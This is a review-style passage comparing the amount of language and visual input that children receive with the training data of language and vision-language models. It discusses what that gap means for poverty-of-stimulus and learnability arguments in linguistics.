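# Training Data Far Beyond Human Experience and the Cognitive Plausibility of Language and Vision-Language Models

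## What it means to call a model cognitively plausible

Psychologists have used neural networks to study language learning since the 1980s. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that change as it trains on examples. The early networks were small, and each learned a single task, such as forming the English past tense. Today's networks write fluent prose on almost any subject, and researchers compare them with children and adults to find out how people acquire and process language.

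Language models appeal to researchers partly because they allow experiments that can't be done on animals or children. "There's no animal model of language," the computational linguist Isabel Papadimitriou told Quanta Magazine (2025), and researchers may not raise a child without relative clauses to see how the child's grammar develops. They can, however, train a network that way. But most of these networks have learned from thousands of times more words than a child hears, and from web pages rather than conversation. Whether the comparison is informative about people depends on what the researcher claims and on how closely the model resembles a person in the respects that matter to that claim. This resemblance is usually called cognitive plausibility.

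### How the two kinds of model learn

A language model is a network that learns to predict words from their context. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Millière (2024) describes the training loop in *Language Models as Models of Language*. The training program takes a stretch of text and has the network assign a probability to every token that could come next. At first these predictions are no better than chance. The program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole corpus. No one has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text.

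The error on each word is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Training lowers the average surprisal, and a network learns grammar because it improves the predictions. After "the keys to the cabinet", the verb "are" is more likely than "is", so a network whose prediction depends on "keys" makes smaller errors than one whose prediction depends on the nearer noun, "cabinet". Nearly all current models use the Transformer, in which each prediction can draw directly on every earlier word in the passage, with learned weights for how much each word counts.

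Masked models, of which Google's BERT is the best known, learn to predict a few hidden tokens in a passage from the words on both sides. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, doubt that these models suit the study of acquisition, since children learn to produce sentences and masked models cannot. A next-word model can generate text and, like a listener, has only the preceding words to work from. Either kind of training is called pretraining when it comes first and uses a large general corpus. Commercial chatbots are then trained further to follow instructions.

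A vision-language model relates images, or video frames, to text. One common training method is contrastive training, which OpenAI used for its CLIP model in 2021 and which requires a large collection of captioned images. One part of the network, the vision encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers, and another part turns a caption into a list of the same length. The program takes a batch of, for example, 1,000 pairs and measures how similar each image's list is to each caption's, so every image has one right caption and 999 wrong ones. It converts the similarities into probabilities, and the error is again a surprisal, in this case the surprisal of the right caption. It does the same from captions to images, then adjusts both parts of the network to make matching lists more similar and mismatched lists less similar. After enough batches, the list for the word "dog" is close to the lists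 for photographs of dogs, and a researcher can give the model a picture-vocabulary test much like a child's, checking which of four pictures is nearest to a word.

### Four respects in which a model can be plausible

Beinborn and Hollenstein (2024) wrote *Cognitive Plausibility in Natural Language Processing* hoping to get closer to a definition, but by the end they could not name one approach that would make a model more plausible in its behaviour, representations and procedures all at once. Matusevych (2024) points out in a review that the book does establish that plausibility is a matter of degree and has several dimensions. Cognitive plausibility is therefore best understood as the degree to which a model could be true of people in a particular respect, and the phrase means little unless that respect is stated.

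Beinborn and Hollenstein's dimensions describe a finished model's behaviour, representations and procedures. The last two can be grouped as the model's inner workings. Studying learning adds two more dimensions, the model's input and its learning process, which is how the model changed in response to that input.

Input includes the amount and kind of language a learner receives, and what accompanies it. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, list advantages for both models and children. A typical language model gets far more text, most of it edited and punctuated, while a child hears intonation, sees and feels things, and interacts with people who respond.

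A model can have plausible input without having a plausible learning process, which is the way experience changes the learner. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, asks entrants to train language models on at most 10 or 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter. Kosmopoulou and colleagues' 2025 entry went through its 100 million words ten times, for a total of a billion words. The amount of distinct text is plausible, but the model is a much less plausible account of how a child learns, since a child hears most utterances once. The organisers defended repeated passes on the grounds that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from the memory. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no justification for this and that it introduces strong assumptions about how children acquire syntax.

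A model's inner workings are the representations and computations between its input and output. Two learners can give the same answers even if one matches new sentences to thousands of stored phrases and the other forms abstract categories such as "noun". The psychologist Ben Ambridge has suggested that language models are like the first learner, because they have enough parameters to memorise a great deal. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) treats this as an empirical question and reports results that make abstraction a viable account.

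That leaves the model's behaviour to compare with people's: which sentences it rates as acceptable, where it makes mistakes, and how well its surprisals match human reading times. Greater accuracy does not always make a model more plausible because, as Millière observes, people often make grammatical mistakes and large models rarely do.

How much each respect matters depends on the kind of explanation. Cognitive scientists often use the vision researcher David Marr's scheme, which separates the problem a mind solves from the steps it takes and from the brain tissue that carries them out. According to the entry on models of language learning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), researchers who model only the problem often put no limit on memory, but they still make sure the model receives no more information than a person does. Implausible input is therefore a fault even by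 this lenient standard.

### Whether children need innate knowledge of grammar

Much of the interest in these comparisons comes from a dispute older than the models. Nativists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, hold that children are born with constraints specific to language that limit the grammars they will consider. Usage-based theorists such as Michael Tomasello hold that general learning abilities, applied to the regularities in what children hear, are enough. Both sides need some inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. They disagree about whether that bias is specific to language.

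The main nativist argument is the poverty of the stimulus. In the version that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a piece of grammar, a child has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and it leaves most of those rules standing.
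3. Children reliably find the right rule all the same.
4. It is hard to see how a learner with only general-purpose abilities could pick that rule out on such evidence.
5. So children must have biases specific to language that lead them to it.

The standard example is the English yes/no question. To turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?", a speaker could move either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause to the front. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) calls these rules the linear and the structural hypothesis. They give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". The structural rule gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" and the linear rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which no English speaker accepts. Questions that would show which rule is correct are rare in child-directed speech,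 the speech that adults and older children address to a child. An older estimate put them below 0.1 per cent of sentences, and Yang and colleagues counted 0.22 per cent. Yet in experiments that Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama published in 1987, children from about four and a half consistently followed the structural rule.

Empiricists, including usage-based theorists, reply that the input is richer than it looks. A child who never hears the telling question may still hear many other sentences in which word groups behave as units, and this indirect evidence could favour the structural rule. Empiricists also argue that a general-purpose learner could succeed, but they need an actual example to support this claim. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) describes the required example as a learner with no innate bias towards language that nonetheless comes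 to respect linguistic constraints. Neural networks are the obvious candidates, though they are not blank slates, since each design generalises in its own way.

Some nativists think the networks' biases count against them as models of people. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that networks often learn artificial languages unlike any human one, such as partly reversed text, as easily as real ones, and that this is what learners without human biases would do. The evidence is mixed. Millière cites experiments by Julie Kallini and colleagues in which GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned scrambled versions of English less efficiently than English.

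### Three claims that researchers make with models

The most modest claim is a proof of concept, showing that a particular piece of grammar can be learned without a particular piece of built-in knowledge. Warstadt and Bowman recommend training the model without the supposed advantage and testing whether it still learns the grammar. The model need not closely resemble a child. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, call this a "how-possibly" explanation and compare it with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of counter on a grid, with the rule that each prefers a modest share of its neighbours, say a third, to be of its own kind. The counters end up in separate blocks. The grid was not a realistic city, but the result undermined the belief that segregated neighbourhoods must come from strong prejudice.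 A network that learns the structural rule could likewise undermine the belief that only an innate constraint can produce it, though it would leave open what children actually do. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), a book on why certain patterns of meaning recur across languages, also treats many of its models as showing what is possible in principle, and discusses their plausibility separately.

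Other researchers use trained networks as models of adult processing rather than childhood learning, and test whether the networks' outputs predict reading behaviour or brain activity. They usually assume that people slow down at unexpected words, so a word's surprisal should predict how long people spend on it. Next-word models do predict reading times and eye movements this way, as well as some brain recordings. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls*, defend the practice. They argue that researchers may use a model to predict human behaviour if its pattern of performance matches that of people, and that prediction matters more than explanation. They also concede that the model's probabilities have to be linked to human measurements such as reading times, and that this link is often loose.

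The most ambitious claim is that the model learns as a child does. Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, uses the term reverse engineering for building a system that works at full scale, takes in realistic data and mimics language acquisition as researchers observe it in infants. Dupoux proposes "cognitive indistinguishability" as the measure of success. A model and a person are indistinguishable on a given set of tests when their results overlap numerically. This has to hold at all ages, because the order in which skills appear is part of what needs explaining. Infants begin to learn which sound sequences their language allows well before they have finished learning its individual sounds. They are also surprisingly resilient to differences in how much speech they hear. The amount can differ tenfold, yet they all start to babble in syllables between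 about 6 and 10 months. A reverse-engineered learner should show the same order and the same resilience. However, Dupoux's tests measure what the learner knows at each stage, so a model could pass them with inner workings quite unlike an infant's.

The amount of training data matters most for a reverse-engineered learner, because such a model is supposed to learn from as much input as a child gets. Dupoux concluded that the machine-learning systems of the time failed as models of infants because they used too much input, including labels that no infant gets. His example was Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser trained on more than 10,000 hours of transcribed recordings. For a proof of concept, the importance of the amount depends on the view being tested. A model trained on any amount of text can be used to challenge the view that grammar is in principle unlearnable from examples. But the poverty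 of the stimulus is an argument about what children hear, so a model that bears on it must learn from about as much language as they do. The amount matters least directly for a model of adult processing, since the claim is about the finished network's predictions, although training on far more text than any adult has read may also change those predictions.

A model can match a person's behaviour even though no person could have learned it the same way. Suppose a network rates "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" above an ungrammatical version, as a five-year-old would. If the network has had ten thousand times as much text as a child, and such questions are equally common in it, the network has met ten thousand times as many of them. Yang and colleagues raise the worry that a child's input may contain too little evidence, and that networks succeed only by making up for this with more data.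 The network's correct answer cannot rule that out. As OECS notes, different mechanisms can turn the same input into the same output, so even a perfect fit to human behaviour doesn't prove that people use the model's mechanism. Suzuki and Sugawara therefore require that a model meant to explain how people produce the behaviour take in the same type of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour, and have internals that correspond to human neural mechanisms at some suitable level of abstraction. They judge that current large language models do not yet meet these requirements.

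## How much language and vision people and models receive

By the age of five, a child has heard roughly 6 to 60 million words. The largest training sets of disclosed size contain more than 30 trillion tokens. Developers can count these tokens exactly, but researchers estimate a child's total by recording a sample of what the child hears and scaling it up. Their estimates therefore depend on when they record and whose speech they count.

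### From an hour of recording to a year of speech

The psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley produced the best-known estimate. In the 1980s they visited 42 American families once a month for about two and a half years and recorded an hour of talk each time, then scaled the hourly counts up to a 14-hour day. According to Scientific American, children in families on welfare heard 1,500 fewer words an hour than the children of professionals, or about eight million fewer a year. Over four years that adds up to the "30-million-word gap" that has influenced advice to parents ever since. But only six of the families were on welfare, and the researchers usually recorded in the early evening, when families talk a lot. Some parents may also have talked more because an observer was in the room.

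Later researchers recorded children at home without an observer present. The child wears a recorder in a chest pocket from waking to bedtime, and software called LENA (Language Environment Analysis) separates the voices and estimates how many words adults spoke nearby. Its counts averaged 2 per cent lower than those of human transcribers across 70 hours of recordings. In recordings from 329 English-speaking families around Denver, children heard about 12,700 adult words in a 12-hour day, or 4.6 million a year. The daily figure is less than half of the 30,000 words that researchers often take from Hart and Risley. Children whose mothers had a college degree heard about 3,000 more words a day than the other children, a gap of four million words by age four. The Denver data showed a 30-million-word gap only between the most talkative 2 per cent of families and the least talkative 2 per cent.

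Some of the difference between the two estimates comes from the length of the recording. Researchers recorded 44 infants in both hour-long videos and daylong audio, and counted two to four times as many nouns per minute in the videos. A day includes long quiet stretches, which are left out when researchers extrapolate from a lively hour. Near-continuous home recordings, such as those of the First 1,000 Days project, should need much less extrapolation.

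LENA's count leaves out televisions and other devices, as *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* explains, and the speech of other children. It includes adults talking to each other, because the software can't detect whom a speaker is addressing.

The Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank estimates upper and lower bounds rather than an average. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), his upper bound is about a million words of speech a month, or 60 million by age five and a little over 200 million by age 20. Someone who reads two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, adds about 10 million words a year, and a well-read 20-year-old may have encountered 400 million words in all. The lower bound, for children who hear little speech, is 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five. *Children,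 but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) keeps this monthly range and puts the upper bound by age three at 30 to 40 million words.

Yang and colleagues compare three estimates of how many words children receive in their first five years: 15 to 55 million from Hart and Risley, 10 to 35 million from the daylong recordings that Gilkerson's team published in 2017, and 6 to 60 million from Frank. All three ranges include 15 to 35 million, so a figure in that range is a reasonable central guess for an American child. Children start talking well before age five, and *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports Frank's estimate that toddlers start producing clear sentences after about 10 to 30 million words.

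### Overheard speech and differences between cultures

Families vary widely around these averages. In another set of daylong recordings, of children aged two to four, adults spoke about 3,200 words a day in the quietest home and about 45,500 in the most talkative. Cultures also differ greatly, but the size of the difference depends heavily on whether researchers count only speech addressed to the child.

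Among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, people spent less than one minute per daylight hour talking one-on-one to children under four, according to *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019). This estimate excludes speech to a group. It comes from nearly 44,000 observations in six communities, where an anthropologist noted every half hour what each person present was doing. But the children have about eight people around them at any moment and hear about ten minutes of conversation an hour, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers study the universality of language acquisition in children* (2017).

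Estimates of how much language a child receives depend heavily on what counts as input. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) assumes that a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, one minute of speech an hour comes to roughly 600,000 words a year, about an eighth of the Denver average. Ten minutes an hour of overheard conversation would come to roughly six million, which is above the Denver average. A Tsimane child therefore looks either severely deprived of language or quite typical, depending on whether overheard conversation counts. Using recordings, Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024) found in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population* that their estimate of Tsimane children's total input quadrupled when they counted background, overlapping and non-linguistic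 vocalisations as well as clear speech close by.

Cristia and colleagues also give counts from an earlier comparison of Yucatec Mayan and Chicago children at 13 to 14 months. The Chicago children heard 11 times as many utterances addressed to them (605 against 55), but only about three and a half times as many in total (946 against 275). Other children produced 8 per cent of the sentences that the Chicago infants heard and 60 per cent of those that the Mayan infants heard, so a count of adult words, like LENA's, would miss most of the Mayan infants' input.

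It isn't clear how much overheard speech teaches. In a LENA study of 29 Spanish-learning toddlers in the United States, vocabulary correlated with the amount of speech addressed to a child but not with the amount overheard. But Tseltal Mayan children in Mexico hear only 3.6 minutes an hour of speech addressed to them, about a third of the North American figure, and still start using single words and then word combinations at the usual ages, according to *Early language experience in a Papuan community*. Either they learn from what they overhear, or children need less directed speech than Americans typically provide. Bazin and colleagues suggest that words from television may not teach as much as a parent's either, since parents often gesture or refer to things the child can see.

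Comparisons with language models are fairer when they count all the speech a child hears, including overheard speech, because nobody addressed the web pages in a training set to the model. Counting only speech addressed to the child would make the data gap even larger.

### Tokens, words and years of listening

Many companies now keep the size of their training sets secret. Frank gives half a trillion tokens for GPT-3 and a trillion for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. Meta reported about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Alibaba about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025.

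A common way to make such numbers intelligible is to convert them into years of listening. At 10 million words a year, which is a little below Frank's upper bound, the sum for Llama 3.1 is:

15,000,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 10,000,000 words a year = 1,500,000 years

This calculation counts each token as a word, but longer words are often split into several tokens, and punctuation marks take up tokens too. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word, so 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, or 1.1 million years of listening. The ratio is different for other languages. Training sets also contain program code, and converting those tokens to years of listening makes little sense because people don't listen to code.

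| Model | Training tokens | Years, if a token is a word | Years, at 0.75 words a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 8 billion | 800 | 600 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion | 50,000 | 37,500 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1 trillion | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 15 trillion | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 3.6 million | 2.7 million |

The figure for GPT-2 comes from *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which makes a similar conversion. It assumes 30,000 words a day and treats tokens as words, which gives 821,250 years for the 9 trillion tokens of a smaller Llama model. ScienceBlog's *Toddlers Crush ChatGPT* gives a much lower figure of 92,000 years. At 10 million words a year, that would be a little under a trillion words, about the size of Chinchilla's training set.

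The estimate depends more on the assumed rate of human listening than on the difference between tokens and words. A person would need 2.4 million years to hear Llama 3.1's 11 trillion words at the Denver average, and more than 9 million years at Frank's lower bound. These conversions are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

In 2023, Frank estimated that language models receive up to five orders of magnitude more language than children, and at least three more than even the most literate adults. Training sets have since grown, and Llama 3.1's contains about 28,000 times as many words as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered, so the gap for adults is now more than four orders of magnitude. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that children have heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13, and that the gap between models and a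 typical learner is five to six orders of magnitude.

### Unique words and presentations

These totals don't show how many times the learner sees each part of the text. The BabyLM entry that trained for ten epochs, or ten passes through its corpus, had 100 million words of text but saw a billion words counting repeats. At 10 million words a year, the text alone equals 10 years of speech, and the total with repeats equals 100 years.

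The challenge's word limits apply to unique text. The organisers set no limit on epochs in the first two years and allowed at most ten from the third year. They defended repetition by appealing to human memory, but Bazin and colleagues consider this argument unsupported.

A second epoch is a poor imitation of remembering, though the organisers are right that learning doesn't stop when a sentence ends. The network gets every sentence again, word for word, whereas people usually keep the gist of a sentence but soon lose its exact wording, which is the evidence for learning grammar. Children do hear some things repeatedly, such as bedtime books and daily routines, but the estimates of what they hear already include those repetitions.

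Repetition probably helps the models as well. Mueller and colleagues found that scores in the second challenge rose strongly with training computation. Because more epochs and larger networks both require more computation, the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

The appropriate count depends on the claim. Corpus size, not counting repeated passes, is the better measure for claims about whether a child's input contains enough evidence for a rule, because ten passes through a corpus can't add an example of a construction that the corpus lacks. The number of presentations matters more for claims about how children learn from that evidence.

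### Images and waking hours

Vision has no natural unit to match the word. One option is to divide a child's waking time into still frames. *Scaling cross-situational word learning* assumes 4,000 waking hours a year, which at one frame a second gives 14.4 million images a year.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web, which equals 28 years of seeing at that rate. Meta trained DINOv3, a 2025 vision encoder that learns from images without captions, on about 1.7 billion images, or nearly 120 years. Both figures are far smaller than the million years for text. They also depend on the frame rate, which is an arbitrary choice. At ten frames a second, a child would pass CLIP's total before turning three and DINOv3's at about twelve.

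Unique data and presentations differ here too. CLIP went through its images 32 times, for 12.8 billion presentations, or almost 900 years at one frame a second. Its images are also more varied, since web photographs come from millions of places, while successive seconds of a child's day mostly show the same few rooms and people. But the child sees continuous motion, which photographs lack, with objects turning, disappearing behind other things and coming back.

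For learning what words mean, the relevant unit of data is an image paired with language. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* estimates, from video of children's everyday lives, that children hear 697 utterances an hour. At 4,000 hours a year, that makes 2.8 million pairs of a view and an utterance annually, so a child would need about 143 years to collect as many pairs as CLIP's 400 million. This comparison still overstates how useful the child's data is, because a web caption usually has something to do with its picture, while much of what people say around a child has nothing to do with what the child is looking at.

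### Visual bandwidth

Some researchers argue that comparing word counts badly understates what a child takes in. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has popularised a version of this argument that counts bytes. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres. If each carries 10 bytes a second, a child receives 20 megabytes a second, and by the age of four, after 16,000 waking hours, has received about 10¹⁵ bytes. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens, at about four bytes each, are 6 × 10¹³ bytes. On this reckoning, the four-year-old has received nearly 20 times as much data as the model.

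The factor depends heavily on the assumed rate, falling to about two at one byte a second per fibre. More importantly, bytes measure how much data a channel can carry, not how much the receiver can learn from it. Each moment's view is almost the same as the last, so most of the stream is predictable. Very little of it bears on language. For example, a child can't learn which auxiliary verb to move when asking a question by looking at a kitchen many times.

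Blind children receive almost no visual data, yet Mueller and colleagues note that they learn language largely without difficulty. Yang and colleagues make the same observation to justify training their models on text alone. This is the most direct evidence that children don't need large amounts of visual data to learn language from so few words. Sight may still help, since Mueller and colleagues also cite evidence that it speeds up language learning. Blind children also have touch, hearing and people who respond to them, so their success doesn't show that children can learn language without sensory experience.

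The bandwidth argument is stronger for vision itself. A vision encoder trains on at most modestly more images than a child sees, and perhaps no more. For a model of visual learning, the content of the images is more likely to be a problem than their number.

### Evolution as pretraining

Another argument is based on evolution, which shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model's parameters start out random. If evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, then a model's whole training set should be compared with the experience of both a child and the child's ancestors, and the child no longer seems to learn from so little data.

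Frank lists evolution first among the possible explanations for the gap. Some developmental psychologists believe infants have "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events before learning much about them. Others think the brain's structure leads infants to acquire such knowledge quickly. In either case, infants would need less experience to get started.

Evolution is pretraining only in a loose sense, however. A network pretrained on English text knows English, but evolution could not give a child that knowledge, because children inherit their parents' genes and not what their parents learned. A newborn can acquire any language equally well. The genome also stores far less than a large model's parameters do. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the whole body. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take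 up about 810 gigabytes at the usual precision, more than a thousand times as much.

A defender of the comparison between evolution and pretraining can answer that a useful bias need not take much space to encode. A disposition to treat groups of words as units might take little, and it could save a learner from considering a vast number of wrong rules. This is a good answer, but it makes evolution look less like pretraining and more like the design of the learner, which engineers do in the case of a network.

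It also creates a problem for anyone who wants to use language models against nativism. If evolution gave children a head start worth trillions of words, then children begin with something that an untrained network lacks, and the network's eventual success would not show that a child could have learned without it. The size of the data gap is compatible with the nativist view that this head start includes knowledge of grammar. It is also compatible with empiricism, since empiricists can accept a head start provided that it consists of general abilities or of knowledge about objects and people.

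## What a model's success or failure can show about human learning

When a model learns a piece of grammar without an advantage people supposedly need, the result applies to children only under certain conditions, which Warstadt and Bowman set out.

### The learnability argument

For structural rules, a successful experiment would support the following argument:

1. The model has no innate bias towards structural rules.
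2. The model's input is no richer than a child's, and the model has no other advantage over a child that would help it learn the rule.
3. The model learns the structural rule.
4. A learner without the bias can therefore acquire the rule from a child's input.
5. So children don't need the bias to acquire it.

The argument is against one premise in the case for nativism, that what children hear favours neither the linear rule nor the structural one. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020) states this premise separately. The premise is false if a model that starts with no structural preference learns the structural rule from only what children receive.

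Although the model must lack the bias, Warstadt and Bowman allow it to have general biases no stronger than a person's. Untrained networks seem to meet this requirement for structural rules. In one experiment, researchers trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, on questions that fitted both rules. None of the networks settled consistently on the structural rule, and a later experiment with Transformers had a similar result.

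The conclusion is also modest, because children may have an innate bias that they don't strictly need. A child born with useful knowledge has an advantage over one who must learn it.

If a model is trained on far more text than a child hears, the premise about input is false. Even if the model behaves perfectly, its success shows only that a learner without the bias can acquire the rule from some amount of text. A nativist who thinks children's input is too thin can accept this conclusion.

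The "that-trace effect" in English shows how much the amount of data can matter. English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" and "Who did you say that Sue loves?", but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?" The question word can stand for the inner clause's subject only without "that". Ziv and colleagues cite counts that the linguist Colin Phillips discussed in 2013, from 11,308 utterances of child-directed speech. Without "that", the question word stood for an object 159 times and for a subject 13 times. With "that", it never stood for the subject and stood for something else twice.

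If "that" made no difference, a sample of this size should contain about 2 × 13 ÷ 159 = 0.16 fronted subjects with "that", so a learner can conclude almost nothing from finding none. In a corpus ten thousand times as large, with the same proportions, the expected number is about 1,600, and finding none would be nearly conclusive evidence that English forbids the pattern. Children hear far more than 11,308 utterances, so their evidence falls somewhere between these two cases. Nativists and empiricists disagree about whether it is enough, and a model trained on the larger corpus can't show which side is right.

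Fluent language models, however much text they needed, are good evidence against the stronger claim that grammar cannot be learned from examples alone, even in principle. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates this claim from the one about children's actual input. Some of the support for the in-principle claim came from a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold. As Millière explains, Gold showed that for many classes of languages, no learner is certain to find the correct grammar from correct example sentences alone. Many people took this to mean that innate knowledge must narrow the options, though the theorem's assumptions are unlikely to hold for real learners.

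Researchers who write about models and innateness often have this in-principle question in mind. Marco Baroni's *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) collects examples. Shammur Chowdhury and Roberto Zamparelli, for instance, wrote in 2018 that a network that reproduced fine-grained human intuitions would be evidence that exposure to language is "in principle" sufficient. Exposure can be sufficient in principle even if the exposure children actually get is insufficient.

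### Success and failure with different amounts of data

What a result supports depends both on whether the model succeeds and on how much data it had.

| | Human-sized data | Far more data than a child gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Model succeeds** | Good evidence that children could learn the grammar without the missing bias, provided the model has no other advantage. Children may have the bias anyway. | A learner without the bias can learn the grammar from enough text. Whether a child's input is enough remains open. |
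| **Model fails** | Weak evidence that people need the bias. The model may have failed for lack of something else that children have. | Good evidence that people don't learn this grammar the way the model does. No evidence about what people have that the model lacks. |

A model's successes are easier to generalize to people than its failures, because researchers can take advantages away from a model more easily than they can give it all the advantages a child has. A text-only model that succeeds when trained on as many words as a child encounters does so without sight, intonation or anyone to talk to. Millière argues that if a model can learn the grammar despite these handicaps, people, who don't have them, should be able to learn it too.

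A model's failure is evidence that people would fail too only if the model has at least every advantage that a person has. Internet-scale language models don't, because they have more text than any person but little of a child's other experience. Still, a network that hasn't learned a rule from several centuries' worth of text is unlikely to have learned it from five years' worth, so children must learn the rule some other way. They could be relying on innate grammar, what they see, conversation or a better general-purpose learning method, and the failure doesn't show which.

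A failure on human-sized data is weak evidence for the same reason, and also because a small change in training might turn it into a success. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives an example. In 2018, researchers trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned the linear rule. In 2025, another team used the same data with a different, more realistic training objective, and its models learned the structural rule, so the data had been sufficient.

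An older example is a 1980s network that learned the English past tense. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince devoted much of their critique to the odd units of sound it used, called Wickelphones. The criticism was fair, but it applied to that network rather than to networks in general, and later researchers stopped using the units.

Researchers also disagree about how well a model must perform to count as successful. Millière's 2024 review lists ten studies of models trained on roughly as much input as a child receives, and rates nine as at least moderately favourable to learnability. Bazin and colleagues require scores close to 90 per cent and look separately at the constructions that nativists cite. They conclude that consistently high performance still takes more data than a human receives. In their view, models have neither refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument nor shown that children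 need innate grammar.

### Linguists for and against the models

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi wrote in 2023 that the success of language models "undermines virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" in generative linguistics, the tradition that Chomsky founded. He also proposed treating the models as theories of human language, and better ones than the generative tradition has produced. His claim about innateness is plausible if the "strong" claims are about what can be learned in principle, but models trained on internet-scale text can't support it as a claim about what children can learn from the speech around them.

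In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) don't think models replace linguistic theory, but they call them "working proofs of concept" for accounts in which grammar is gradual and comes from use. They cite a 2015 claim by Martin Everaert and colleagues that a statistical learner without built-in formal structures could never distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" Networks have since learned many long-distance dependencies between a question word and the gap it fills.

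In their reply to the commentators, Futrell and Mahowald do not deny that children have innate biases, but they argue that these biases could be soft, making some grammars more likely without forbidding others, and that many could be useful for tasks other than language. Large models are a good demonstration that soft, general biases can be enough when text is plentiful. Futrell and Mahowald want researchers to use smaller models to study whether such biases are also enough for a child. They add that finding some structures to be unlearnable from human-scale data would also be informative.

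The neurobiologist Johan Bolhuis and three linguists, including Moro, call the models "useless for linguistics" in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025). They say that children can build grammatical structures "even without any relevant input", while models need enormous amounts of training. They also point out that children pass through stages in which they use structures that adults around them don't use. They contrast the 70 megawatts that a data centre in Memphis needs to run 100,000 processors with the roughly 20 watts that a human brain needs. Futrell and Mahowald answer that linguists often train much smaller models, at a cost of about 36 cents in electricity. The objections about data and energy are much weaker against child-scale models, but the objection about developmental stages applies to models of any size.

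In *Linguistics in the Age of Language Models*, Salhan (2025) distinguishes critics who see substantive differences between models and human learners from those who see an irreducible difference. Substantive differences, such as the kind of evidence available to the learner, can at least be tested experimentally. Chomsky seems to think the difference is irreducible, since he has said that models in principle "can tell us nothing about language".

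The linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir also raise objections that would still apply to a model trained on less data. People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but linguists generally attribute this to limited working memory rather than the speaker's grammar. Katzir and his co-authors see no such division between knowledge and performance in a language model. They also argue that a model provides only probabilities, whereas people can recognise that a sentence is unlikely but correct, or likely but incorrect, as with the common kind of mistake in "The keys to the cabinet is on the table".

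Futrell and Mahowald agree that probability and grammaticality differ. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a higher probability (about 2⁻⁴⁹) than the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" (about 2⁻⁵⁵), because the second sentence uses rarer words. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a single grammatical point, so that word choice and meaning stay nearly constant. If a model consistently gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, it has at least learned something that correlates with the rule. Futrell and Mahowald consider this ordinary experimental practice, since linguists also infer what people know about grammar from their responses to matched sentences.

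In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues that networks and children differ so much in training environment and learning resources that a network's success without something can't show that it is unnecessary for children. The article also lists three findings as signs that networks lack human biases. Unlike children, networks exposed only to a degraded language don't create a well-structured one. Networks also lack the critical period that people have for learning language, although adding an innate bias to a network brings it closer to people in this respect. Finally, networks readily learn languages that people supposedly cannot.

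### Impossible languages

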